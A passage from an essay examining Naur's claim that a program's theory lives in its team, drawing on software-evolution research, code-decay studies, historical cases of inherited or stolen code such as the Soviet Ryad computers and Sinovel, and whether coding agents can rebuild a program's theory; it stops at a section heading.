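The definition of survival is also too broad to settle the matter. It requires only that somebody change a lot of code, whether or not the changes fit the design. By this standard group A's compiler survived too, although its original structure had become useless.

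The projects that died are no better as evidence for Naur. He predicted that strangers would be unable to respond intelligently to requests for change, but a volunteer project can also die because no stranger wants to take it over. The survival rate reflects both willingness and ability, and we can't use commit counts to separate the two.

Companies are a somewhat better test, because a manager can assign a successor who didn't volunteer. Of the 12 software professionals whom Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed, eight had helped revive a project after everyone who understood a crucial part of it had left. So revival isn't as rare in business as Naur expected, and these teams evidently got something working again. But it took a lot of work. One interviewee said that getting a project back on track had taken up to six person-months. Another said that departed engineers usually answered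 questions in general terms when the new team needed details. Two had seen teams give up on parts of the old code and rewrite them from scratch, as Naur would have advised.

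## Why does working code lose value over time?

Working code can lose value even if its authors never leave. A payroll program that calculated a payslip correctly in 2016 will calculate the same payslip correctly today, provided there is still a machine that can run it. But the program is worth less now, partly because the tax rules have changed and partly because ten years of edits have made it harder to change.

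### Programs that the world can overtake

The computer scientist Meir Lehman began studying this in 1969 with a confidential report for IBM, which paid it little attention (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013, *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*). By 1980 he had divided programs into three types.

An S-program solves a problem that a specification defines completely. Burke's Roman numeral converter is either right or wrong, and nothing that happens in the world can change that. A P-program tackles a problem that people can state exactly but a computer can only solve approximately, such as choosing the best chess move, so programmers may keep improving the approximation for years. An E-program, such as a payroll program, carries out part of a human activity. Lehman observed that such a program becomes part of the world it models. Once the clerks have the payroll program,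 they rearrange their month around it and soon ask for reports that nobody wanted when they did the sums by hand.

Lehman also thought that programmers could keep dividing an E-program until every piece was an S-program, according to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of his 1980 paper. If he was right, much of the payroll program, such as the routine that rounds an amount to the nearest cent, never goes out of date. The parts that age are the tax rates and the decisions about which pieces the program needs and how they fit together.

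Lehman proposed three laws of software evolution in 1974, had expanded them to eight by 1996, and came to apply them only to E-programs. Under the law of continuing change, an E-program satisfies its users less and less unless people keep adapting it. Under the law of increasing complexity, each change makes the program more complex and later changes harder, unless somebody does extra work to simplify it. The law of conservation of familiarity limits how fast a program can grow, because its developers and users have to stay familiar with it.

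Lehman's law of familiarity is the one closest to Naur's argument. Lehman explained it by saying that the effort of absorbing a change grows faster than the size of the change. In one operating system he studied, releases that changed modules at an unusually high rate caused a lot of trouble, and the developers spent much of their time afterwards cleaning up. Naur might have said that they had changed the code faster than they could understand it.

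### What Linux confirmed

Lehman drew only the first three of his eight laws from a single system, IBM's OS/360, although *The Divine Software Engineering Comedy* (2025) criticizes him for basing all eight on one. He and his colleagues later gathered data from other companies' programs. Because those companies kept their code private, outsiders could do little to check the results until they could study open-source software.

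In *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000), Godfrey and Tu examined 96 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its growth had been speeding up for years, though they had expected it to slow as the kernel became larger and more complex. In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson later looked at 810 versions from 1994 to 2008 and found that growth had become steady after the developers changed how they released new versions, but still hadn't slowed.

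Herraiz and colleagues compared the main studies of open-source programs. All confirmed the law of continuing change and a related law that programs must keep gaining functions. Most contradicted the laws of increasing complexity and conservation of familiarity. In Linux, conservation of familiarity held only between major releases, which brought sudden large changes.

Counting studies overstates the evidence against increasing complexity. Israeli and Feitelson found that the average complexity of a Linux function, roughly the number of separate paths through it, was falling, but mainly because developers had added many small functions. If a program has ten functions with a complexity of 20 and someone adds thirty with a complexity of 2, the average drops to 6.5, but the original ten are as hard to change as before.

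Other studies inferred complexity from growth, assuming that a program should grow more slowly as it gets harder to change. But much of the Linux code consists of drivers for particular devices and support for particular processors, which Israeli and Feitelson describe as practically external to the core. Someone can add a driver for a new printer without touching the code that manages memory. Lehman's law also allows for work that keeps complexity down, so a program that stays simple doesn't refute it.

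Linux has never lost its team, so it is a poor test of what happens to a program without one. An older comparison may be more informative. In a 1988 thesis that Herraiz and colleagues describe, Pirzada found that the growth of commercial versions of the Unix operating system slowed as Lehman predicted, while versions from universities and research laboratories grew quickly. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the slowdown. So the law of continuing change is well supported, and increasing complexity looks like a common result of neglect that a capable and attentive team can avoid.

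### Parnas's two causes

David Parnas (1994) argued in *Software Aging* that software ages in two ways. The first is that its owners fail to keep up with what people expect. He was sure that his first software product, built in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want to use it.

He called the other cause "ignorant surgery". A program's designer usually has a simple concept in mind, and anyone who understands it can find the parts that a change affects. People who don't understand it make changes that break its rules, and maintainers then have to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program.

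This happened to group A's compiler, and Parnas explains it in nearly the same way as Naur. In Naur's account a program dies when its team dissolves, but by Parnas's description a team could also lose its theory without losing any members, if outsiders edited the code for long enough.

The two causes also make each other worse. If the owner leaves the payroll program alone, its tax rates will soon be wrong, but having someone unfamiliar with the program correct them risks damaging the design. Parnas thought even good designers could not prevent all ageing, because they can only make a program easy to change in ways they foresee.

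Parnas was much more hopeful than Naur about repairing old code. He recommended restructuring it and writing the missing documentation. He once asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. To do this, the student had to examine every routine closely. The student suggested some changes, and the program worked again. This counts against Naur's view that strangers can't revive a program from its text. But Parnas doesn't say how large the program was or how much help the student had, and getting a program to work again is easier than extending it well.

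### Measuring decay in a telephone exchange

Parnas argued from experience and used medical metaphors. Eick, Graves and colleagues, in *Does Code Decay?* (2001), looked for signs of decay in the records of a telephone switching system. The system was about fifteen years old and had around 100 million lines of code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. Nearly all the developers the researchers met felt that the system was getting worse.

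Eick and colleagues call code decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. Difficulty alone doesn't show decay, since some code is hard to change because its task is difficult. They couldn't measure decay directly, so they looked for indicators of it in one subsystem of about 2,500 files, to which developers had made roughly 130,000 edits.

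One indicator was the span of a change, or how many files it touched. The chance that a change request would touch more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. A wider span suggests that code which belongs together has become scattered. The system's designers had assumed, for instance, that a subscriber's telephone stays in one place. Mobile phones broke that assumption, much as staff abroad would break the payroll program's assumption.

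The researchers also drew a map of the subsystem's modules, placing two modules close together if developers often changed both at once. In 1988 the modules formed two separate clusters, one of 11 and one of 26. The distance between the clusters' centres, relative to their spread, was 6.43. It fell to 3.77 a year later and to 3.56 by 1996, when the clusters were no longer visible. Most of the merging happened in the first year, which looks more like the effect of a large new feature than of slow decay.

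One analysis predicted faults by adding up a module's past changes, giving more weight to large and recent ones. A change made a year ago counted for about 47% as much as one made today, and a change made two years ago for about 22%. Adding the module's size and complexity did not improve the prediction. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 1998) reported a simpler version of the analysis, in which a module a year older than an otherwise similar one had about a third fewer faults. Old code that nobody touches is evidently quite safe, and the risk comes from changing it.

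Finally, they compared the hours developers spent on 54 new features. Features that touched more files took more work, but the sample was small and the model explained only 38% of the variation.

These results support Lehman's law of increasing complexity better than the Linux studies do, but the decay was mild. At the end of the period, nearly 95% of change requests still touched only one file, and developers could still add features to a successful product. Some of the increase may reflect the subsystem's growth, and Eick and colleagues say they found no dramatic, widespread decay.

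They also didn't test whether ignorance was to blame. They list staff turnover and inexperienced developers as risk factors, but the change records didn't show turnover clearly. The number of developers who had worked on a module made no difference to its faults, perhaps because the company enforced strict programming standards. The data fit both Parnas's explanation and the simpler one that every change carries some risk, whoever makes it.

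### Is the drop to servicing irreversible?

In Rajlich and Bennett's staged model, a program can stay in the evolution stage, when its team makes major changes, only while it has both a sound architecture and a team that knows it. If it loses either, it drops to the servicing stage, when only small repairs are possible.

Each loss then speeds up the other. A muddled architecture takes more knowledge to change safely, and people who lack that knowledge muddle it further. Bennett and Rajlich think the departure of key people often starts this process. They therefore advise companies to keep their senior architects during evolution, and warn that outsourcing at this stage is very difficult unless the team moves with the program. During servicing, a company can manage with less experienced staff who each know only part of the code.

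They called the drop "irreversible" for practical purposes because they knew of no real project that had reversed it. They were also sceptical of reverse engineering, which tries to recover a program's design from its code. It took a lot of skilled labour, and the recovered design might describe business rules that the company had since abandoned. Even if reverse engineering succeeded, the company would still lack people with the old team's expertise. Most companies preferred to leave the old program alone and build a new interface around it.

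*Adapting the “Staged Model for Software Evolution” to FLOSS* (Capiluppi, Gonzalez Barahona and colleagues, 2007) reports apparent exceptions in free and open-source software. The programs Arla, Gaim and Gwydion Dylan each went through a quiet period before development picked up again. A new team took over Grace after its only developer had abandoned it.

The first three are weak counterexamples because Capiluppi and colleagues detected servicing from code size, typically when a program grew by less than 10% over several releases. They also count the pause before a major release, when developers accept only bug fixes. But a team that stops adding features for six months hasn't forgotten how its program works. Bennett and Rajlich meant a loss of ability, which code size doesn't measure.

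Grace is a better case because the people did change. Like the rescues Avelino and colleagues counted, it shows that a new team can take over a closed project. It doesn't show whether that team could extend the program without harming its design.

Bennett and Rajlich also have little evidence that the decline is irreversible, since they only report knowing of no case where it was reversed. Their model allows for recovery if a new team rebuilds its knowledge of the program and then restructures the code, because both conditions for evolution would be met again. That would take years on a large program, and the owner might prefer to buy a replacement. It is fairer to call recovery rare and expensive than to call the decline irreversible, though the difference may not matter to an owner with a limited budget.

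### What counts as legacy code

Programmers call code legacy code when it is still in use but its current maintainers find it hard or risky to change, though they disagree about why. Bennett and Rajlich cite an older definition, software vital to an organisation which "we don't know what to do with", and propose a simpler one, any software in the servicing stage. Michael Feathers, a consultant and author of *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004), defined it as code without tests.

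These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. A program written last week without tests is legacy code by Feathers's definition, even if its author remembers every line. A payroll program with excellent tests isn't legacy code by that definition, even if its whole team has just resigned, but Bennett and Rajlich would probably say it has dropped to the servicing stage.

Feathers's definition is the most useful to a programmer who has to make a change soon, because tests will reveal many accidental side effects. It doesn't cover group B's problem, a change that works but doesn't fit the design.

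In 2000 Bennett and Rajlich thought the legacy problem had faded, perhaps because organisations had replaced so many old programs before the year 2000, but predicted it would return in a worse form. Governments now report many legacy systems. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, named 11 critical federal systems as most in need of modernisation. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. In Britain, the *State of Digital Government Review* (2025) estimated that legacy technology made up 28% of central government systems in 2024, up from 26% the year before.

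These systems still collect taxes and pay benefits, so they resemble the dead programs that Naur described. But the official figures don't measure understanding. The British definition includes products that their suppliers no longer support, and a department can understand such a product well but lack the money to replace it.

### Code that depends on data, settings and chips

Machine-learning code ages in all these ways and in some others. The classic account is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google. Technical debt is the extra work a team faces later because it put off or rushed earlier work. The paper estimates that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages.

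"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" argues that ordinary boundaries between parts of a program don't hold when a model learns from data. The paper sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose that an AI company's data preparation code discards every document with a quality score below 0.5, and that another team produces the scores. That team improves its scoring model, and the new scores tend to be lower. The filter now discards twice as much text and the next model is worse, even though nobody has edited the filter and its tests still pass.

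Settings cause similar trouble. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that a mature system can have more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and that engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought. The gradient cap of 0.7 is one such setting.

An example from 2025 shows how far code can depend on hardware. That September, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made its Claude models give worse answers. On one of the several makes of chip the company uses, the serving code had sometimes dropped the most likely next word, or part of a word, and in December 2024 engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper compiler fault that gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and settings.

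The engineers at Anthropic could consult their own code, its history and each other, and they still didn't know everything their workaround was doing. A successor would have had less information and might have removed the workaround sooner.

Tests also help less than they do for payroll, because there may be no exact answer to compare the output with. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a language model the same request 1,000 times, with settings that should have produced the same answer every time. They got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server's arithmetic changed slightly depending on how many requests it was processing together. They could fix this by rewriting some of the low-level code, but the new code ran more slowly.

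Upgrades to outside tools also cause sudden failures, as they did for the coding agents' answers in *Knowledge as Code*. A codebase that depends on many of these tools can therefore break in an afternoon after working for a year.

### A copy that falls behind

Code can also lose value because a better version exists elsewhere. Suppose an AI company licenses a copy of its million-line training code to another firm, with no later updates, and rewrites 20% of its own existing lines every year. Both numbers are invented.

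If every line is equally likely to be rewritten, the share of the copy that still matches the company's version after *t* years is 0.8ᵗ. But programmers usually leave some code alone and rewrite other code repeatedly, so the table also shows a codebase in which half the lines are stable and half are active. Programmers rewrite 2% of the stable lines and 38% of the active lines each year, which still averages 20% in the first year.

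| Years since the copy | All lines alike | Stable half | Active half | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% | 38% | 67% |
| 3 | 51% | 94% | 24% | 59% |
| 5 | 33% | 90% | 9% | 50% |

After three years, 59% of the old lines the firm has still match the company's current code. Most of these are in the stable half, which probably includes routine work such as reading files. In the active half, where the company has been making its improvements, only 24% still match.

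The firm will also find it harder to use the company's later fixes, even if the company publishes them. Suppose a fix edits ten scattered lines, and each line independently has an 80% chance of staying the same for a year. After one year, the firm's copy would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of still having all ten lines in their current form. The real chance would be higher, because the lines in a fix tend to be close together and programmers often rewrite neighbouring lines together.

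The number of matching lines is only a rough guide to the copy's value. The copy can still do everything it did on the first day, and some of the company's rewriting will only have tidied the code. But changing a single number, like the 0.7, might matter more than rewriting 10,000 lines. The firm can improve its copy too, and will have to when it buys new chips. Each improvement makes the copy more useful to the firm but makes the company's next fix harder to apply.

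## What have outsiders managed to do with codebases they took or inherited?

The firm whose licensed copy fell further behind every year was invented, but real organisations have often worked with large codebases that other people wrote, with very different amounts of help from those people. The Soviet Union and its allies obtained IBM's software without any of its programmers. Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, stole control code and hired an engineer from the company that owned it. The American software company Avant! used code from its competitor Cadence, where its founders had worked. When the community behind the office suite OpenOffice split, two groups continued with almost the same code.

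If Naur was right, successors who brought knowledgeable people with them should have got much further than those who had only files and manuals.

### IBM's software without IBM's programmers

In the mid-1960s IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers in which programs written for a small model also ran on the larger ones. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, estimated that the System/360's software took IBM and its customers several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years to develop. The Soviet bloc wanted to use this software on its own new family of computers, the Unified System, also known as Ryad.

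Soviet programmers had little experience with software of this kind. Most of their machines could hold only one program in memory at a time, so they had never needed a modern operating system, which shares a computer's memory and devices among several programs. Users wrote nearly all their programs themselves, usually in machine language, and could rarely run a program from another computer centre.

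Getting IBM's software was the easy part. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, and Goodman thought the United States could not effectively keep the programs or their documentation from the Soviet bloc. Several countries in the bloc had legally bought smaller System/360 machines, which came with the software and the right to join SHARE, the main group of IBM users. They also acquired some material covertly. V. K. Levin, who became deputy head of the Moscow institute that led the project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that many ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals.

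The institute hired a large number of new graduates to work under an experienced programmer, M. R. Shura-Bura. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, calls this the decisive factor in adopting IBM's software. In 1970 the institute sent programmers to East Germany, which had one IBM computer suitable for experiments. A year later it had a second-hand System/360 running in Moscow. The programmers could therefore read the manuals, watch the original system run and occasionally talk to its users, but none of their colleagues had written it.

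### How far the Soviet bloc got

Accounts differ on when the work began, so it is hard to say how long it took. The official history dates the decision to follow IBM to December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet official had leaked it about five years earlier. Another Soviet ministry had tried to build computers compatible with the System/360 in the late 1960s, but failed because of inexperience and inadequate circuits. The first prototypes of the Unified System appeared in 1971, and production began in 1972. Within two months the first small batch was back at its factory in Minsk for "redesign".

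Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, called the new family of computers "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360. A year later Goodman qualified this, writing that the engineers had built different circuits that obeyed the same instructions, so that IBM's software could run on them. They had not copied IBM's machines part for part, which he believed nobody had ever done with a major computer system.

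According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), an East German Ryad computer, the ES-1040, ran an unmodified IBM operating system and application programs without any problems. When Hungarians tried to run an IBM program on a Soviet-designed model, the ES-1020, they failed.

The CIA attributed such troubles to the microcode, the lowest layer of the software. Many System/360 models carried out each instruction as a series of smaller steps, which were stored in the machine as microcode. IBM's engineers had written it for the speeds of IBM's circuits, and it was practically useless on Soviet ones. The designers of the ES-1020 may have tried to use it anyway, which would explain some of the early failures. The first customers needed a software developer to rewrite the programs that controlled the flow of data in and out of the machine. Eventually the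 Soviet engineers had to write their own microcode for every model.

They had more success with the operating systems. By 1980 they had two, DOS ES and OS ES, that had all the major features of IBM's. They left the commands and system messages in English, so at some sites the operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

The CIA reported that Soviet programmers had translated the IBM software they took without any significant upgrades or modifications, and it saw little sign that they could extend it. It gave two reasons: competent systems programmers were scarce, and the Soviets did not deeply appreciate "why IBM operating systems are structured the way they are". This fits Naur's view of programming, since the team had read the code carefully enough to move it to another machine but, by the CIA's account, did not know the reasons behind it.

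The CIA was judging from a distance, though, and its report contains a partial exception. Programmers in Minsk had produced a version of DOS that could also run programs written for an older Soviet computer, the Minsk-32. IBM had no reason to offer this, so the Minsk programmers must have understood the system well enough to add a useful feature themselves. Later versions of OS ES also differed much more from IBM's originals.

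Levin rejects the charge of direct copying and stresses that the engineering was original. But he also says the habit of following IBM limited what his institute would try. Other engineers found they could build better networks by combining the large computers with small ones of a different design. His institute showed no interest, because this did not fit what had become its "traditional" pattern of adapting IBM software. Users had to wait until 1985–87 for facilities that let a significant number of them work interactively at terminals, and by then personal computers were arriving.

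Meanwhile IBM had moved on to the System/370, and the Soviet bloc began to duplicate it. The bloc tried and failed to get a blanket licence for some of the new software. The CIA estimated that Soviet general-purpose computers had been about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s, and expected the gap to grow. It predicted that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

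### Did having the code save any time?

Goodman concluded that the Soviet bloc took as long to complete its version as IBM took to create the original. The CIA attributes the same judgement about the operating systems to "Western experts", who may have included Goodman.

This is surprising, because a borrower can skip much of the work. Goodman, Glick and colleagues (1981) estimated these savings in *Software Technology Transfer and Export Control*, a study for the US Department of Defense. They imagined a typical program of 100,000 lines that takes 500 person-months over two years, and asked how much work a foreign team would save by acquiring the results of each stage.

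| Stage | Person-months | Calendar months | Total saving if the team has everything up to this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and specifications | 50 | 3 | 10% of the work, 3 months |
| Design | 125 | 5 | 35% of the work, 8 months |
| Coding and checking | 125 | 9 | 60% of the work, 17 months |
| Integration and testing | 200 | 7 | |

A team with the finished code and all its documents still has 40% of the work to do, because it has to make the parts run together on its own equipment. Goodman and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that the team loses nothing in reading the documents and needs no time to learn the program. Naur would have objected to this assumption. In the Soviet case, learning and adapting the program seem to have taken at least as much work as the team saved on writing it.

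But IBM's own schedule is a harsh standard, because IBM was the most experienced computer company in the world and the Soviet team included many recent graduates. A fairer comparison is with how long that team would have needed to write a comparable system from nothing. It might well have needed much longer or given up. Levin says that nobody in the Soviet Union was then prepared to make a serious attempt. Goodman and colleagues thought that the main benefit of copying might be avoiding a wrong design, since a team that copies a working system at least knows that the pieces fit together.

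The delay also had causes unrelated to understanding the code. The CIA mentions innumerable small problems from hardware differences and the difficulty of motivating young programmers to do tedious translation. The borrowers had hoped to use the huge stock of application programs written for IBM machines, but by 1979 they had probably adapted fewer than they had planned. Goodman blames a lack of memory in most installations and a shortage of trained people, and adds that much of the software may not have suited Soviet needs.

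Goodman and colleagues compared all this with a project they knew first-hand, an American operating system for the IBM 360/50 called ADEPT-50. A team built it from scratch in the late 1960s, starting with four experienced designers and later adding junior programmers as their apprentices. Within a year the juniors could maintain the system and produce new releases, and after another year or two they were leading their own projects. The report therefore ranked apprenticeship among the most effective ways to transfer software skills, above delivering source code with detailed documentation.

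ADEPT-50 was a single project, with no comparison group that had to learn from the files alone. Goodman and colleagues also thought a Soviet team might repeat the juniors' progress by taking over maintenance of an American product, although more personal help would make this much easier. So they agreed with Naur that the best way to learn a program is from people who know it, but not that this is the only way.

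### Stolen code in wind turbines

Sinovel wanted much less from the code it took. Its supplier AMSC, formerly American Superconductor, had developed technology that controls a wind turbine's connection to the electricity grid, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Wind Power Firm Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2018). By the US Department of Justice's account of the trial, Sinovel owed or had promised AMSC more than $800 million and wanted to use the technology without paying.

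Two Sinovel managers recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who led the automation engineering department of an AMSC subsidiary in Klagenfurt, Austria. On 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded AMSC's source code from a computer in Wisconsin. Sinovel then commissioned several turbines in Massachusetts. The US Department of Justice reported after the sentencing that Sinovel had compiled the stolen code and installed the resulting software in those turbines.

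According to the indictment, which the US Department of Justice announced in June 2013, Sinovel wanted to use the code to produce new turbines and to equip existing ones with low-voltage ride-through, which keeps a turbine connected when the grid's voltage briefly drops. The charges already covered the turbines in Massachusetts, so the first use came at most 27 months after the download.

So Sinovel could run the program, and upgrading existing turbines may have required some modification. Prosecutors had to prove that Sinovel copied the code, not that anyone there understood it, and the Justice Department's announcements don't describe what Karabasevic did to adapt it. As head of his department, he must have known what the software was for and how it behaved in a turbine, though he may have written little of it himself.

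He shouldn't get all the credit for the speed. Sinovel was an existing customer, so it presumably had turbines with the equipment that the code controlled. The Soviet engineers had to make IBM's software work on circuits it was never meant for, while Sinovel may have needed little more than a compiler and somebody who knew which files to use.

There is no evidence that Sinovel extended the program or tried to. A company that steals software to avoid a bill only needs the software to run. A federal court in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel in January 2018 and later imposed the maximum fine. AMSC suffered severe financial hardship after the theft.

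### Cadence's former employees

Avant! is the best example of a company that took both code and people. Cadence Design Systems sold software for designing computer chips. In 1991 four of its employees left to found a competitor, first called ArcSys and later Avant!, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business teaching case. Gerald Hsu, a senior Cadence executive, became head of Avant! in 1994, and the company then hired several of Cadence's most important programmers. *A Nest of Software Spies?* (Burrows, 1997) reports that Cadence's chief executive recalled Hsu claiming he was only taking time off at the beach.

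Cadence sued Avant! in 1995. Its evidence included a statement from a business partner of both companies, who had compared a Cadence program with ArcCell XO, a forthcoming Avant! product. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that he had found more than 4,000 identical strings of characters. Courts later established that two Avant! products, ArcCell and Aquarius, contained literal copies of Cadence's source code, according to Design & Reuse's *Cadence to seek huge damages, Apollo injunction*.

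In 2001 Avant!, Hsu and five other employees pleaded no contest to charges of stealing trade secrets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Avant CEO Resigns After Sentencing* (2001), a co-founder and three other executives received jail terms, while Hsu got three years of probation and resigned. The company paid a $27.0 million fine, and the court set restitution to Cadence at $195.4 million, according to the securities filing reprinted in O'Reilly's *Cadence Design Systems and Avant! (B)*. A later $265 million civil settlement brought the total Cadence received to about $460 million, according to its law firm, Keker & Van Nest.

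Avant! had earlier done more with the code of its rival, Cadence, than Sinovel did with AMSC's. Within about four years of its founding, it had built commercial products that competed with Cadence's. It then sold another program, Apollo, and Cadence wanted a court to stop those sales too. Lawyers expected a harder fight over trade secrets than over copied lines of code.

Whether Apollo contained Cadence's code matters a great deal for Naur's argument. If it didn't, the former employees had written a new program largely from what they knew, as Naur would expect of people who have the theory. If it did, they had used that knowledge to extend the stolen code. Neither case shows what strangers could have done with the same files.

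The copying is hard to explain if the text is worth little compared with the theory. These programmers knew how to write chip-design software, and some had presumably worked on the code they copied, but they still took it at considerable legal risk. A large program takes years to write and debug, and without a copy, even people who understood it perfectly would have to do that work again.

### The two heirs of OpenOffice

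OpenOffice's licence allowed anyone to copy and change its code. In 2010 the database company Oracle acquired the project, and later that year a large part of its community left to start LibreOffice from the same source code. In 2011 Oracle gave the original to the Apache Software Foundation, where it became Apache OpenOffice.

LibreOffice began with experienced developers employed by the Linux companies SUSE and Red Hat. Another 80 developers joined within two weeks of the announcement, although sceptics thought the initial base was too narrow, according to Red Hat's *A brief history of LibreOffice*, an insider's account. *Long-Term Sustainability of Open Source Software Communities beyond a Fork* (Gamalielsson and Lundell, 2012) studied the developers after the split and found strong signs that the LibreOffice community would last.

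Gamalielsson and Lundell's longer study, *Sustainability of Open Source software communities beyond a fork* (2013), also covered Apache OpenOffice. LWN's news item on the study, *Paper*, quotes their conclusion that LibreOffice had so far been more successful at growing its communities. They thought it was too early to say whether either project would last. In *The Schisms of Open/Libre/Only Office*, Meeker later described the Apache foundation as "holding a brand nobody wanted to develop", though by then LibreOffice had split as well.

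The split resembles an experiment in that both groups started with nearly the same program, but nobody assigned developers to the groups at random. People who knew OpenOffice may have made LibreOffice successful, or they may have joined it because they expected it to succeed. Apache OpenOffice also had people who had worked on the program before the split, so the two projects differed in how much continuity they had, and comparing them can't show what happens when there is none.

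Another explanation, from Gamalielsson and Lundell, is that the choice of licence significantly affects how easily a project attracts contributions. The two licences also helped LibreOffice more directly. It could adopt improvements from Apache OpenOffice, but Apache's rules kept Apache OpenOffice from taking LibreOffice's code. Once LibreOffice had more developers, this advantage helped it stay ahead, however well either group understood the program.

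The number of contributors doesn't measure understanding either, so we can conclude only that a large program stayed in active development after leaving its owner, with some of its old developers working on it and many newcomers learning beside them.

### Former authors and other explanations

| | System/360 software | AMSC's turbine code | Cadence's chip-design code | OpenOffice, as LibreOffice |
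|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the successors got it | Mostly legally | Theft | Theft | Open licence |
| Who already knew it | Outside users, but none of IBM's programmers | One recruited department head | Founders and several key programmers | Part of the former community |
| What they did with it | Ran and modified it, with few extensions by 1980 | Ran it in several turbines | Built competing products | Kept developing it |
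| Time needed | About as long as IBM | At most 27 months | About four years to rival products | No long break |
| What happened next | Copied IBM's next generation | Conviction and fine | Prison terms and large payments | Outgrew Apache OpenOffice |

The groups with more insiders generally got further, as Naur would have predicted, but we can't tell why from four cases that differ in so many other ways. IBM's operating systems were huge, and the Soviet bloc had to make new hardware for them at the same time. Sinovel only wanted to run its program. Avant! had to please customers who could buy from Cadence instead, while a Soviet computer factory earned rewards mainly for the number of machines it built. According to Goodman, managers in the planned economy had little reason to care whether the software served its users well.

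Comparing members of the Soviet bloc is more useful. The East Germans had no IBM programmers either, and they worked from the same published material as their Soviet colleagues. Yet they built the machine that ran IBM's operating system unchanged, and in 1980 the CIA thought they were furthest along with the software for the next generation. Neither country had the original programmers, so something else must explain the difference. The CIA praised the skill and craftsmanship of East German engineers, and Goodman mentions their closer contact with the Western computing community. Some of that contact will have been with people who knew IBM's systems well, so personal help may still have mattered. But the comparison shows that successors without access to the original programmers can get quite different results from the same code.

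Companies outside the Soviet bloc had also copied the System/360's design, and Goodman considered the Japanese the most successful. They competed for IBM's customers and dealt with Western engineers far more freely than Soviet programmers could. Their success suggests that outsiders can build on a design when skill, good components and demanding customers make up for much of what the original team knew.

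Former authors therefore seem to save a successor time and improve the odds of success, especially when the successor wants to extend a program. A successor can run a program without them, and the Soviet bloc modified programs a good deal without them. None of these groups was as isolated as the new team that takes over a dead program in Naur's argument. Even the volunteers who rescued abandoned open-source projects had often worked on the code before its core developers left.

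### The thefts that leave no record

We know about Sinovel and Avant! because somebody took them to court, so we hear more about literal copying, which is the easiest kind of theft to prove. Investigators could compare strings of characters in Avant!'s products, and the builders of the Massachusetts turbines helped convict Sinovel. A thief who only studied stolen code and then wrote a different program would leave far less evidence, though that thief might have understood the code best.

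Failures are also likely to stay hidden. If a company steals a program and gives up after a year of trying to make it work, the victim has no product to examine. The known cases probably make stolen code look easier to run than it usually is, and may also make thieves look less able to build on it.

Recruited insiders are probably overrepresented as well. An employee who leaves for a competitor is an obvious suspect, and investigators can check when they resigned and what they downloaded. An intruder who copies the files from another country may never be identified, let alone questioned about how useful the code was. A public leak, such as that of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, becomes known without a prosecution, but a company that quietly uses the leaked files has no reason to report how well that worked.

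## Can AI systems recover a program's theory from its text?

The Soviet programmers who adapted IBM's operating systems had to understand the code without IBM's help, and too few people could. A programmer who takes over a program today can give the files to a coding agent, which can read thousands of lines in a minute, run the program and try out a change. If Naur was right, this should help less than one would hope, because the files never contained the theory.

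Programmers disagree about whether an agent can form a theory of a program by reading its text. Some say a language model can't have such a theory at all. Others say an agent forms one whenever it works on the program, and that its real weakness is losing the theory afterwards.

### Does an agent do the work?

Dave Gauer (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, takes the first view. Gauer starts from Ryle's comparison of a theory to a path. A farmer who has made a path can stroll along it, but to make it he had to mark the ground, dig and carry gravel. Similarly, someone who has a theory can easily explain any part of it, but they did not arrive at it by explaining it. Gauer argues that language models train on the texts produced by the work of building theories but never do that work. A model may seem able to explain a program, but Gauer writes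 that "the appearance of a thing is not the thing".

This is a fair objection to a model that answers from its training alone, but a coding agent also works on the particular program. It guesses why a payslip is wrong, tests the guess and tries another if it fails, which looks more like digging than strolling. Gauer wrote in spring 2025, when agents did much less of this.

Ryle's work is also hard to use in support of a distinction between real understanding and a perfect appearance of it, because he rejected the idea that a hidden inner act makes an outward one clever. For him, having a theory is an ability that shows itself on many different occasions, so one lucky fix wouldn't count. His work therefore gives us a reason to look at how agents perform over a wide range of tasks rather than decide beforehand whether they can have a theory.

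Jørgensen, in *Programming as Theory Building (and What 2026 Might Demand)*, agrees with Gauer that it is projection to say models think or know things. They may be right, but a company that needs its payroll program changed can manage with anything that serves the same purpose as a theory.

### A theory that lasts one session

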